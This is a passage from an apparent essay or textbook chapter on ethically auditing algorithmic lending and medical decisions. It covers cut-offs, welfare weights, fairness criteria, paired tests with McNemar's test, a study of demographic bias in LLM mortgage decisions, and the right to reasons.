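where $n$ is the number of patients. At a cut-off of 20%, for example, four needless biopsies cancel out one detected cancer. Researchers repeat the calculation at many cut-offs, since patients and doctors disagree about how bad each error is.

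The choice of cut-off can be finely balanced. The recent prostate study *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings* compared a simpler rule for deciding who needs a biopsy with a model that combines scans and a blood test. At a 25% cut-off, the model avoided 44 biopsies and missed no additional significant cancers. At 30%, it avoided 65 but missed six.

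On these figures, the higher cut-off spares another 21 men a biopsy, of whom 15 have no significant cancer and six do, so it avoids 2.5 needless biopsies for each cancer missed. A man should prefer the 25% cut-off if he thinks a missed cancer is more than 2.5 times as bad as a needless biopsy, and the 30% cut-off if he thinks it is less than that. The study suggests that a higher cut-off may suit patients who particularly want to avoid a biopsy or who have other serious illnesses, but it recommends neither cut-off for everyone.

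Even a range that experts regard as reasonable can cover large ethical differences. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers cut-offs from 5% to 30% for sending a sample of breast cells for further checks. A missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary check at a cut-off of 5%, and 2.3 times as bad at 30%.

### Why nobody can avoid the judgement

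Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. No amount of evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but we would accept with much less evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Rudner was arguing against a view of science similar to that of some developers, who would say that their model only states facts and that the ethics begins when somebody uses it.

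The argument applies to software that labels people. Marking an applicant as "will default" or a scan as "cancer" means accepting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence, so the software's developers have decided how much evidence is enough.

Rudner argues that scientists still have to judge whether the evidence is good enough, even if they only report probabilities and leave other people to act on them. A bank's model could return "8%" and the lending department could set the cut-off, but for Rudner, reporting that figure means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 8%, which requires the same kind of judgement.

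His answer is correct, but it shows less than he needs. A developer who reports a probability of 8% has already made some judgements of this kind, such as how much data to collect before releasing the model. But a bank and a borrowers' charity could both use that figure and set very different cut-offs, which they could hardly do with the label "refuse". An auditor should therefore treat a reported probability as an ethical commitment, but a smaller one than a label.

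Rudner thought scientists could be more objective by being precise about which value judgements they were making, and that leaving those judgements to intuition or habit put part of their method out of control. A developer who keeps a 50% cut-off because it is the software's default is leaving such a judgement to habit.

### Whose cut-off it should be

In 2022 the philosopher Jonathan Birch and three colleagues argued that developers of medical software should not build in a single cut-off. Their main example is breast screening, where a program estimates the probability that a scan shows cancer and someone has to decide whether to recall the patient. The developer could have the program hide the probability and recommend recall above a fixed level, such as 70%. Alternatively, the program could show the probability to the clinician, who would discuss it with the patient, or it could base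 its recommendation on both the probability and what the patient has said about risk.

Birch and his colleagues reject the fixed level because women differ in how they feel about a missed cancer, a false alarm and unnecessary treatment. They suggest a questionnaire like the ones financial advisers give investors. When they surveyed patient-advocacy groups in the United States, most respondents were comfortable with some use of AI if a human also read the scan. Most also worried that a person or a program might hide uncertainty from them or manage it without considering their values.

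A clinician could use the *standard gamble*, one of several techniques described in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), to turn a patient's answers into a cut-off. The patient chooses between living for some years in poor health and a gamble with a probability $p$ of living those years in good health and $1 - p$ of dying. The clinician changes $p$ until the patient has no preference. If that happens at $p = 0.9$, the state of poor health has a value of 0.9 on a scale where death is 0 and good health is 1.

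Suppose a patient's answers give a value of 0.90 to having a cancer found and treated, 0.81 to having it missed, and 0.99 to having a needless biopsy. She then loses 0.09 from a missed cancer and 0.01 from a needless biopsy, so her cut-off should be 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 10%. If another patient agrees about cancer but dreads the procedure, and gives a needless biopsy only 0.97, her cut-off should be 0.03/(0.03 + 0.09), or 25%. If the model estimates a 15% risk for both, the first should have the biopsy and the second should not.

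Asking patients about their values raises practical problems. Birch and his colleagues accept that a questionnaire's wording can change the answers, and that some patients have no clear preference, so the software would still need a sensible default for them. The default will probably matter a good deal, since busy clinicians will presumably use it for many patients who do have preferences. Yu and colleagues add that gathering values from each patient takes a long time, so researchers often use averages from population surveys, which may not fit the individual.

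The case for personal cut-offs is also weaker when an error harms other people. Yu and colleagues discuss a 14-year-old boy who is short for no known medical reason and might gain a little height from growth hormone. He may think two centimetres worth two years of injections, while his doctor worries about side effects and his insurer about the bill. A borrower who could choose her own cut-off would have even less reason to consider the bank's losses. For a biopsy, where either mistake mostly harms the patient, Birch and his colleagues are probably right. For a loan, the auditor should ask whether the borrower's interests affect the cut-off, and by how much.

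### Whether some people count more than others

A system can weigh errors sensibly and still value some people's gains above others'. Rosenfeld and Xu use a weighted average of everyone's welfare, which amounts to the utilitarian sum with a separate welfare weight for each person:

$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on person $i$'s gain, $u_i$. A government that wanted to help the poor could give them a weight of 2, so that a gain of \$100 to a poor household would count as much as \$200 to anyone else.

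It is tempting to assume that whoever gets priority must have the higher weight. But a hospital that puts younger patients first may value them more, or may simply have found that the treatment works better in younger people. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a method to separate these explanations. In a simplified version of their model, the value of helping person $i$ is

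$$V_i = w(x_i)\,[\beta_1\Delta_1(x_i) + \beta_2\Delta_2(x_i) + \dots],$$

where $x_i$ stands for the person's characteristics, such as age or ethnicity. Each $\Delta$ is the effect of the help on one outcome, such as income or schooling, and each $\beta$ is how much that outcome matters. The policy should help the people with the highest values of $V$.

The researchers first estimate how much each person gains from the policy on each outcome. They then look for the weights on people and outcomes that best explain whom the policy prioritized.

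A policy can favour a group and still give it a lower weight. Suppose a programme has one place left and gives it to an indigenous household that would gain 30 units of welfare, rather than to another household that would gain 20. By comparing many such pairs, the auditor finds that the programme switches once the other household's gain reaches 27. With equal weights, it would not switch until that gain reached 30. The programme therefore counts a unit of gain to the indigenous household as only 90% of a unit to the other, even though it usually puts the indigenous household first.

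Björkegren and colleagues found this pattern in PROGRESA, a programme Mexico launched in 1997 to pay cash to poor rural families whose children attended school and clinics. PROGRESA gave priority to indigenous households, but those households also benefited more from it. Once the researchers accounted for the larger benefit, the allocation implied a lower welfare weight for indigenous households than for others. In a 2022 version of the study, they estimated the difference at 11.7%.

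The weights are those that would make the allocation the best one available, so they describe the policy. They don't show that Mexican officials cared less about indigenous families, because officials choosing households in the 1990s could not have known how much each would gain. But if the government wanted to count every household equally in revising the policy, the finding would be a reason to give indigenous households more priority than they already had.

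The result also depends on what the policy is supposed to achieve. Suppose one group would gain 10 units of income and 2 of schooling, and another 6 of income and 4 of schooling. The first group gains more if a unit of each counts equally (12 to 10), but the second gains more if a unit of schooling counts three times as much as a unit of income (18 to 16). A programme that puts the second group first may be giving those people extra weight, or it may just be giving schooling a lot of weight. To tell which, researchers need data on many households with different combinations of income and schooling gains.

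### What the method needs

An auditor who wants to recover welfare weights in this way needs three kinds of data:

1. The characteristics of the people the system considered, including those it turned down.
2. The system's decisions about them, and preferably its full ranking.
3. A credible estimate of how much each kind of person gains, on every outcome that matters.

The third is by far the hardest to obtain. A bank rarely knows what a loan did for the borrower, and never knows what a loan would have done for someone it refused. Random assignment can provide a comparison group, as it did when Mexico introduced PROGRESA in randomly chosen villages first. A bank could approve a random sample of applicants near the cut-off and, a year later, ask them and similar applicants it had refused how they were doing. A hospital with more eligible patients than places on a nursing programme could fill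 some of the places by lottery.

The method uses welfare weights to explain whatever the estimated gains don't, so mistakes in the gains lead to mistakes about values. In a model like the one above, if researchers had overstated indigenous households' benefit by about 13% relative to other households', the 11.7% difference would disappear. An auditor should therefore report a range of weights and be slow to accuse anyone of favouritism because of a small difference.

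Even so, the method corrects a common mistake. Recent research, as described on VoxDev, a website about development economics, found that the people who gain most from a cash transfer are not always the poorest. A programme that puts the poorest first may therefore give up some total benefit, and the auditor should describe that as a decision to give the poor more weight.

### Five ways to compare gains

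A system's designers may care how gains are spread even if they have no view about particular people. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for comparing such distributions. Suppose a bank is choosing among three lending rules. Its applicants fall into two groups of equal size, and the rules give the two groups average gains of (10, 4), (8, 5.5) and (6, 6).

| Criterion | The best rule is the one with | Choice here |
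|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest total gain | (10, 4), with 14 |
| Prioritarian | The largest total after giving extra weight to the worse-off, here double | (8, 5.5), with 19 |
| Maximin | The largest gain for the worst-off group | (6, 6) |
| Egalitarian | The smallest gap between groups | (6, 6) |
| Sufficientarian | Every group above some minimum | (8, 5.5) or (6, 6) if the minimum is 5 |

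An auditor can use choices like these to narrow down the weight a bank gives the worse-off group. If that weight is $k$ times the weight on the better-off group, the first rule is best when $k$ is below 1.33, the second when it is between 1.33 and 4, and the third when it is above 4. If a bank chose the second rule with all three available, its $k$ is in the middle range. A bank that chose the third could be following a prioritarian rule with a large weight, maximin or egalitarianism.

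To distinguish maximin from egalitarianism, the auditor could look for a case where the bank could have chosen (9, 7) instead of (6, 6). Everyone does better under (9, 7), so maximin favours it, but an egalitarian who cared only about equality would keep (6, 6). Such an egalitarian would also be indifferent between (6, 6) and (3, 3). The *levelling-down* objection to this view is that equality can improve by making people worse off and helping nobody. Egalitarians usually answer that equality is one value among several, and that other values can outweigh it.

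The sufficientarian criterion is most persuasive when falling below the minimum is disastrous. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) describes ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, with only 40 units available. Equal shares of four units would kill all ten, while giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. But the criterion gives little guidance about gains above the minimum, so the result depends mostly on where the minimum is set. In the table, raising it from 5 to 6 rules out the second lending rule, and lowering it to 4 allows all three.

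### From criteria to loans

To apply a criterion, someone has to decide what a loan is worth to each kind of applicant. The 2023 paper by Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues gives illustrative values of +10 for getting a loan and repaying it, −5 for getting one and defaulting, −1 for being refused one that would have been repaid, and 0 for being refused one that would have ended in default. The paper's imagined stakeholders decide that only people who would repay have a claim on the bank, that men should be compared with women, and that the aim should be to make the worse-off group as well off as possible (maximin).

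If the bank approves a share $a$ of the good borrowers in a group, their average gain on these values is $10a - (1-a)$, or $11a - 1$. With approval rates of 90% for men and 80% for women, the gains are 8.9 and 7.8. An egalitarian would want the bank to close that gap, which here means approving good borrowers at the same rate in both groups. A supporter of maximin would want it to raise the lower gain, even if the higher one rose too.

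Hertweck and colleagues applied the maximin rule to a set of German credit records and found that the lending rule best for the worst-off group approved everyone who would repay. That lending rule would have lost the bank money, as would most of those on the frontier between profit and fairness. A few of the profitable rules gave good results for both men and women, and moving from those towards higher profit reduced fairness a lot for little extra money. The paper leaves the choice of final balance to the people taking part and doesn't offer a principle for making it.

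The illustrative values are also less cautious than they may look. They imply that approval improves a repayer's position by 11 and worsens a defaulter's by 5, so an applicant would be better off with the loan unless the risk of default were above 11/16, or 69%. If a default were worth −50 instead of −5, that limit would fall to 18%. A bank could defend almost any cut-off by adjusting the value it assigns to a default, so the auditor should ask where that value came from and whether the bank consulted any borrowers who had defaulted.

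The choice of criterion can also affect the lender. In Gupta and colleagues' example using German credit data, rules with separate cut-offs for each group could keep about 98% of the lender's maximum utility under maximin. Closing the gap between groups completely, as a strict egalitarian would want, reduced that share to below 75%. A lender who reports that "fairness is too expensive" may therefore have tested only one kind of fairness. But separate cut-offs for men and women, or for different races, can be disparate treatment, so the maximin rule may be illegal.

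### Justice and its shortfalls

Researchers often describe equal approval rates or equal error rates as egalitarian. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi object to this description because most theories of justice concern what each individual should get, whereas fairness measures compare averages for groups. In their view, no system gives everyone exactly what the chosen theory would, and fairness measures are meant to detect whether these errors fall more heavily on one group.

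Suppose a clinic follows a sufficientarian rule that every patient should get at least 5 units of care. In group A, every patient gets exactly 5. In group B, half the patients get 9 and half get 3, so the clinic breaks its own rule, but only for patients in group B. A test based on group averages would not detect this, because group B's average is 6, which is above both the minimum and group A's average.

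On this account, an auditor should first identify the ideal distribution that the system is supposed to approximate, then measure how far each person is from it, and only then compare the deviations across groups. Hertweck and colleagues also distinguish theories that an auditor can check from the actual distribution alone, such as egalitarianism and sufficientarianism, from those that require a comparison with the alternatives, such as maximin and utilitarianism. An auditor can tell from a clinic's records whether everyone got 5 units, but can't tell whether the worst-off patient could have got more without knowing what else the clinic could have done.

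A utilitarian hospital might treat whoever would benefit most, and also make sure that its mistakes don't fall mainly on one ethnic group. Its equal error rates would show concern about who bears the mistakes, but an auditor couldn't conclude from them that the hospital is egalitarian about treatment. Hertweck and colleagues present this as their own interpretation, since researchers have no agreed definition of algorithmic fairness. But it explains why people with very different theories of justice can support the same fairness measure.

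Levelling down is still possible at this second stage. A bank that wrongly refuses 10% of good borrowers in one group and 30% in another could equalise the rates by wrongly refusing 30% in both. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identifies cases where constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off. An auditor who finds that a gap has closed should check which group's figure changed and in which direction.

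### What happens after the loans

A rule that looks fair when a decision is made may not help the people it was meant to help. In 2018, Lydia Liu and colleagues studied a simple model in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. They showed that a fairness rule can fail to improve a disadvantaged group's scores over time, or even lower them.

In one version of the model, a repayment adds 75 points to the score, a default subtracts 150, and a refusal changes nothing. The expected change for an approved borrower with default risk $p$ is

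$$75(1-p) - 150p,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is below one-third. A borrower with a 20% risk can expect to gain 30 points, and one with a 40% risk to lose 15. So if a bank meets an approval target by accepting many people whose risk is above a third, it will lower their average score.

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked whether a fairer rule could benefit one side without making the other worse off. Suppose a lender gains 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even when the risk of default is 16.7%. Lending to people just above that risk costs the lender very little at first. Those who repay then come back with higher scores and become profitable customers, which can more than cover the original loss. The lender misses this gain if it judges each rule only by today's applicants.

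The researchers tested the idea by simulating 500,000 applicants, using US data on the credit scores and repayment of Black and white borrowers. They gave fairness a weight between 0 and 1 in the lender's objective and used maximin, which here meant reducing refusals in the group with more of them. When a repayment added 75 points, every weight below about 0.19 was a mistake, because a higher weight would have made the lender or the worse-off group better off without making the other worse off. The fairer rule lowered the minimum score for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and left it unchanged for white applicants.

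The result was different under an egalitarian rule, which also narrowed the gap by raising the minimum score for white applicants, from about 600 to 700 at some weights. White borrowers were 88% of the population, so the lender lost more on them than it gained on Black borrowers, and it did best by giving fairness no weight. The size of the effect also grew with the number of points a repayment adds to a score. As that number rose from 37.5 to 150, the range of mistaken weights grew from 0.09 to 0.27.

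These findings come from a simplified model with a single round of lending, and the effects of real loans vary far more. The simulation also measured fairness by counting refusals. A rule can do well on that measure while approving people who then default and end up with worse credit scores, which was Liu and colleagues' original concern.

Valdrighi and colleagues found a particularly misleading case of this when they judged the lender by accuracy instead of profit. They assumed that repayment never raises a score and that a default lowers it by 150 points. As the simulated lender gave more weight to fairness, it approved more Black applicants, many of whom defaulted and became less likely to repay in future. The lender's accuracy then improved because more of the people it later refused would have defaulted. An auditor who looked only at approval rates and accuracy would have seen both improve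 while the borrowers became worse off. Checking the borrowers' scores would have revealed the harm.

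## Testing for rules that hold whatever the outcome

A lender that gives fairness a weight in its objective, like the simulated one in the last section, will give up some fairness if the profit is large enough. Deontologists think some rules shouldn't be traded off against profit. When a bank's policy contains such a rule, an auditor needs to know whether the software follows it, and whether it would still follow it if that became expensive.

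### Five duties and how developers code them

Five duties come up repeatedly in lending, hiring and medicine. Developers have a usual way of coding each one, with its own weakness.

| Duty | Usual code | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use protected characteristics | Leave race, sex and similar fields out of the inputs | Other inputs can carry the same information |
| Treat like cases alike | Limit how much decisions can differ between similar people | Someone has to define "similar" |
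| Obtain consent | Block any data without a recorded permission | People may agree only because refusing would cost them |
| Give true reasons | Translate the inputs that lowered the score into standard reason codes | The codes may not match what drove the decision |
| Allow people to contest the decision | Send disputed cases to a member of staff who can change the result | Staff may nearly always follow the score |

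An auditor can check whether a system respects consent by testing three versions of one loan file. In the first, the applicant lets the bank use her pharmacy records. In the second, the bank holds the records but she has refused permission. In the third, the bank has no such records. The second and third files should get the same score. If they don't, the auditor can alter the contents of the records in the second file. If the score changes, the system is reading data it has no permission to use. If it doesn't change, the system is probably penalising her for refusing, which would make applicants' consent less meaningful because they could be giving it to avoid the penalty.

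To test how contested decisions are reviewed, the auditor can plant an obvious error in a sample of files, such as a default that belongs to another customer, and count how many of these errors reviewers correct on appeal. If they correct only two in twenty, the review is mostly a formality.

The first two duties are harder to code, and researchers have proposed formal definitions of both.

### Why leaving out a field may not be enough

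*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that leaves race out of its model and uses car colour will overcharge members of that group.

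In an invented example, two drivers both score 2 for aggression, and an index of their taste for red cars equals the aggression score, plus 1 if the driver belongs to the group. The driver in the group scores 3 on the index and the other scores 2, so an insurer that prices by the index alone charges the first driver more. To stop race from affecting the price in this example, the insurer has to use the first driver's race to subtract the 1 from her index, and it can then charge both drivers the same.

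"Do not use race" and "do not let race make a difference" are therefore separate duties, and a system can meet one while violating the other. US lenders can't make the insurer's correction, because Regulation B bars them from using race as a variable in a scoring system. Before testing for either duty, an auditor should establish which one the deployer has promised to meet.

### Treating like cases alike

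Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the old principle of treating like cases alike into a formula. Let $d(x,y)$ be the distance between two people, from 0 if they are alike in every way that matters for the decision to 1 if they are completely different. Let $M(x)$ be the probabilities of the different decisions about person $x$, and $D$ the difference between two such sets of probabilities. A system is *individually fair* if, for every pair of people,

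$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y).$$

If two applicants are 0.1 apart on the chosen measure of distance and the bank approves one with a probability of 80%, it must approve the other with a probability between 70% and 90%. Within that limit, the bank may maximise whatever it likes. Dwork and colleagues call the limit a hard constraint, under which the bank cannot discriminate between people the measure treats as alike.

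An ordinary cut-off breaks this rule. Our bank approves everyone with a default risk of up to 9.1%, so it is certain to approve an applicant at 9.0% and certain to reject an almost identical one at 9.2%. Suppose a difference of one percentage point in risk counts as a distance of 0.1. An individually fair bank could let the chance of approval fall steadily from 100% at a risk of 4.1% to zero at 14.1%. The applicant with an 8% risk, who is certain to get her loan under the cut-off, would then have a 61% chance. Many people would find a lottery for loans stranger than a cut-off, and a bank that says it treats like cases alike has probably not considered using a lottery.

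Individual fairness protects applicants from a kind of abuse that equal approval rates allow. A company required to approve equal shares of two groups could deliberately choose minority applicants who were likely to default, then present the defaults as proof that lending to the minority was a mistake. Individual fairness rules this out because the scheme involves rejecting good minority applicants while accepting similar ones from the majority. But it doesn't guarantee anyone a good result, since a bank that refused everybody would satisfy it.

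Most of the ethical judgement is in choosing how to measure the distance between people. If the bank counts two people with the same income as alike, it must treat them alike even if one has much larger debts. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. An auditor who finds that a lender wrote its own measure in private should examine that measure before examining the lender's decisions.

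### What would have happened to the same person

Kusner and colleagues compare each person with a version of themselves. Their definition calls a prediction *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for a person with characteristics $x$ and group $a$, and any other group $a'$,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}=y \mid x,a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}=y \mid x,a),$$

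where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $A \leftarrow a'$ means that we change the person's group to $a'$ and let everything that depends on it change too.

Calculating this takes three steps. The analyst uses the person's known data to estimate background factors that the data don't show, such as the driver's aggression, then changes the person's group, and finally works out how the rest of the file would change. The driver's aggression stays at 2, her index falls from 3 to 2, and a fair insurer's price stays the same. The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only factors that group membership does not affect.

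This duty is very demanding. Suppose that prejudiced employers turn down qualified applicants from one group, and that some of those applicants later default on loans because they have no job. Even a bank that knew exactly who would default would not be allowed to use that knowledge, since some of those people would have repaid had they belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues accept this result because they want predictions that don't carry past injustice forward. But the bank would be lending to people who cannot repay, and a default would hurt them as well as the bank.

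The method also needs a causal model, an account of what affects what. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone has to choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge how close they are to the actual one. Two analysts could disagree about whether a Black applicant, had they been white, would have grown up in the same neighbourhood or gone to the same school, and so reach opposite verdicts on the same loan. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) argues that a decision can be fair without meeting the definition of counterfactual fairness. I would treat a claim of counterfactual fairness as a claim about the deployer's causal model until someone has defended that model.

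### Telling a constraint from a price

Once the auditor knows what a rule forbids, the next step is to find out whether the rule has a price. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, show that both kinds of rule fit one formula. The designer picks the system with the highest value of

$$E[v] - h,$$

where $v$ measures how good the decisions are apart from fairness, and $h$ is the cost of unfairness. For a constraint, $h$ is infinite whenever the system breaks the rule, and for a price it is finite.

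Suppose a bank maximises its profit minus \$10,000 for each percentage point of difference between two groups' approval rates. It will accept a five-point gap whenever the gap earns it more than \$50,000. A second bank will give up as much as 2% of its \$4 million profit to avoid any gap, which is \$80,000. A third allows no gap at all. Each has to choose between a model with no gap and a more profitable one with a gap of five points:

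| Extra profit from the gap | \$10,000 per point | Up to 2% of profit | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$20,000 | No gap | No gap | No gap |
| \$60,000 | Gap | No gap | No gap |
| \$500,000 | Gap | Gap | No gap |

The three banks behave identically in the first row, so an auditor who looked only at ordinary business might conclude that all three follow a firm principle. As in the earlier test with pharmacy records, the auditor should raise the stakes for each bank until it breaks the rule or the stakes exceed anything it could plausibly face.

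To find the profit at which the second bank would accept the gap, the auditor has to make the gap more profitable while leaving the rest of the business unchanged. Multiplying all the profits by ten doesn't work. The first row's gap is then worth \$200,000, which the first bank accepts, but the second bank still refuses because its limit has also grown tenfold, to \$800,000.

The auditor should also vary the size of the breach. If the bank accepts a one-point gap for anything over \$10,000 and a five-point gap for anything over \$50,000, it puts a price of \$10,000 on each point. If it requires \$50,000 in both cases, it puts a single price on breaking the rule, and once it decides to break the rule it has no reason to keep the gap small. If it accepts a three-point gap for a trivial profit but refuses a four-point gap for any profit, it has a constraint with a tolerance.

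An approval gap is a property of a whole model, so the auditor can't run this test by submitting single applications. The bank has to rerun its training, or its choice among candidate models, with the altered figures. If the bank refuses, the auditor can read the training code, but should check how any penalty on the gap is set. A penalty fixed in advance allows a larger gap if the gain elsewhere is big enough, but some training programs raise the penalty automatically until the gap is within the limit, which makes it part of a constraint.

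### A paired test, step by step

Rules about individual decisions are easier to test from outside. A *paired test* means submitting two cases that differ in one feature and comparing the decisions. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's system treats men and women differently could proceed like this:

1. Take 1,000 real applications, including plenty near the cut-off, where a small influence can change the result.
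2. Make two copies of each, one describing a man and one a woman, and leave everything else alone.
3. Submit both copies under the same conditions, in random order if earlier cases could influence later ones.
4. Submit some files twice without any change, to see how often the decision varies by itself.
5. Sort the pairs into the four possible results.

| | Man approved | Man refused |
|---|---|---|
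| **Woman approved** | 700 | 18 |
| **Woman refused** | 42 | 240 |

The system refused 28.2% of the women and 25.8% of the men, a gap of 2.4 points. To judge whether chance could explain it, the auditor can ignore the 940 pairs with matching decisions and look at the other 60. If sex made no systematic difference, those pairs should split about evenly. *McNemar's test* measures how far they depart from an even split. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the woman was refused and $c$ the number in which only the man was,

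$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(42-18)^2}{60} = 9.6.$$

Chance alone would produce a figure above 3.84 about 5% of the time and 9.6 or more about 0.2% of the time. With only a few mismatched pairs, it is better to calculate the probability directly, as for a series of coin tosses. With ten pairs, the probability of a split of 9 to 1 or more uneven, in either direction, is 22/1,024, or 2.1%.

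McNemar's test can miss individual decisions that depended on sex, which matter most to a deontologist. If the 60 mismatched pairs had split 30 to 30, the result would be zero and the two refusal rates would be equal. But if the system always gives the same answer to the same file, sex would still have decided 60 applications. The auditor needs the test to check a rule against favouring men overall, but a single mismatched pair from such a system shows a breach of a rule against using sex at all.

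Developers can also make the test trivial by leaving out the field for sex, because the two copies are then identical and the system passes automatically. The auditor then has to change something that suggests the applicant's sex, such as the first name on a CV. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) regard this approach as a way to avoid a difficulty with race. Nobody can say precisely what it would mean to change a person's race and nothing else, but anyone can change the name on a job application and so change what the employer believes about the applicant's race. The result covers only the effect of that signal, and a name can also suggest age and class.

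### Two neighbourhoods, one mortgage application

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of this kind in lending. It took 2023 mortgage applications from five US states and gave four small open language models two versions of each. One version described the neighbourhood the applicant had chosen, where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. The other described a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar average income. The applicant's own income, debts and loan were the same in both. Each of the 8,373 pairs was run through all four models with four sets of instructions, which produced 267,936 decisions.

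Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the minority versions and 34.0% of the white ones, a difference of 77 applications out of 373, or 20.6 percentage points. McNemar's statistic for those figures is at least 17.9, however many pairs switched in the other direction.

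Sample size strongly affects which gaps an audit can detect. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused 75.9% of applications in Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 73.5% of their white counterparts, and with 1,045 pairs this small gap was significant. In California, the same model's gap for Black neighbourhoods was 11 points, but there were only 44 pairs. It refused five more of the minority versions than of the white ones. Even if there were no pairs in which it refused only the white version, chance would produce a result this one-sided 6.25% of the time, so the California data can't settle whether the model treats the two groups differently. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends working out the smallest gap that an audit could detect in each group.

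Mistral-7B seemed to refuse the two versions at almost the same rate, but it gave very different reasons. In New York's Hispanic neighbourhoods it refused 20.9% of both versions. The models also had to choose from nine standard reasons for each refusal. Among applications that Mistral refused both times, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority version and 2.56 for the white version. It cited "Other", which unlike high debt gives a borrower nothing to fix, in 51.3% of the minority refusals and 7.7% of the white ones.

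Some of the reasons given for refusals could not have been true. The files contained no credit history, yet a version of Llama adapted for finance cited it in 52.6% of its refusals in Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% in the matching white neighbourhoods.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried adding an instruction against bias. The table gives the average gap in refusals, in percentage points, across 15 combinations of state and group:

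| Added instruction | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 4.1 | 12.0 | 8.8 |
| Obey fair-lending law | 0.7 | 6.8 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 0.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 1.8 | 3.8 | 14.1 | 9.7 |

No instruction helped all four models. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood halved its gap, but the model began to cite credit history more often for minority versions. The instruction to obey the law made the use of "Other" more unequal.

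These results have several limitations. The files stated the minority share of the neighbourhood's population as a number, so the experiment shows how the models used explicit demographic information, but gives much less evidence about whether they would infer it from a postcode. Real lenders had refused all the applications, so the results don't cover the stronger applicants whom lenders usually approve. The files had no credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The models were also far smaller than those a large lender could use in late 2026, and the researchers put their instructions in a format that most of the models had not been trained on, which could have weakened the effect.

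Still, the experiment shows why an auditor shouldn't accept an instruction to a language model as evidence of a constraint. The model may not comply with an instruction such as "Ignore the neighbourhood". A lender that wants the minority share to have no direct influence can delete it from the file.

### Why applicants are owed reasons

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to the reasons for decisions about them because they need those reasons for *informed self-advocacy*. This means being able to put their interests to those who decide, and to adjust their own behaviour to the rules. She argues that they should be told which rules led to the decision and what justifies those rules. For example, a bank might tell a refused borrower that two missed payments raised her risk above the cut-off, and explain why it thinks missed payments should count.

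Vredenburgh's argument concerns hierarchical institutions that people haven't freely chosen to deal with. An emergency department clearly fits. A bank fits less well, since a borrower can try another one, but that choice means little if every bank buys its scores from the same agency. The right to explanation is also limited, because she defends it partly on the ground that the burden it imposes is tolerable. An auditor who finds that a hospital suspends explanations during a mass emergency therefore hasn't necessarily found a breach.

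Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, start from the decision-maker's duties instead. They argue that people who make decisions about others owe them *consideration*, both in forming beliefs about them and in acting on those beliefs, and that automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate this duty. On this view, a recruiter who rejects someone because of a score she can't interpret may wrong him even if he would never have asked for an explanation, and sending him a well-written letter afterwards would not put that right.

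Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), however, argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. According to a summary by the research group MINT, they object that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. They have a point about targeting, since an applicant whom the bank wrongly refused may care more about getting the loan than about learning how the model works. But she can hardly show that the refusal was wrong without knowing what it was based on, so a right to contest decisions seems to require some right to reasons.

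### Checking that the reasons are true

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to state its specific, principal reasons. An auditor can test those reasons by changing details in the application and resubmitting it. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with an 11% risk and tells her that the reason was her short time at her address. The auditor resubmits her file with a longer stay, and the risk falls only to 10.6%, still above the cut-off of 9.1%. Removing two missed payments lowers it to 8.4%, and the bank approves the loan. The bank had therefore given her a minor reason and omitted the missed payments, which had a larger effect. When several factors combine to cause a refusal, the auditor has to change them together as well as separately.

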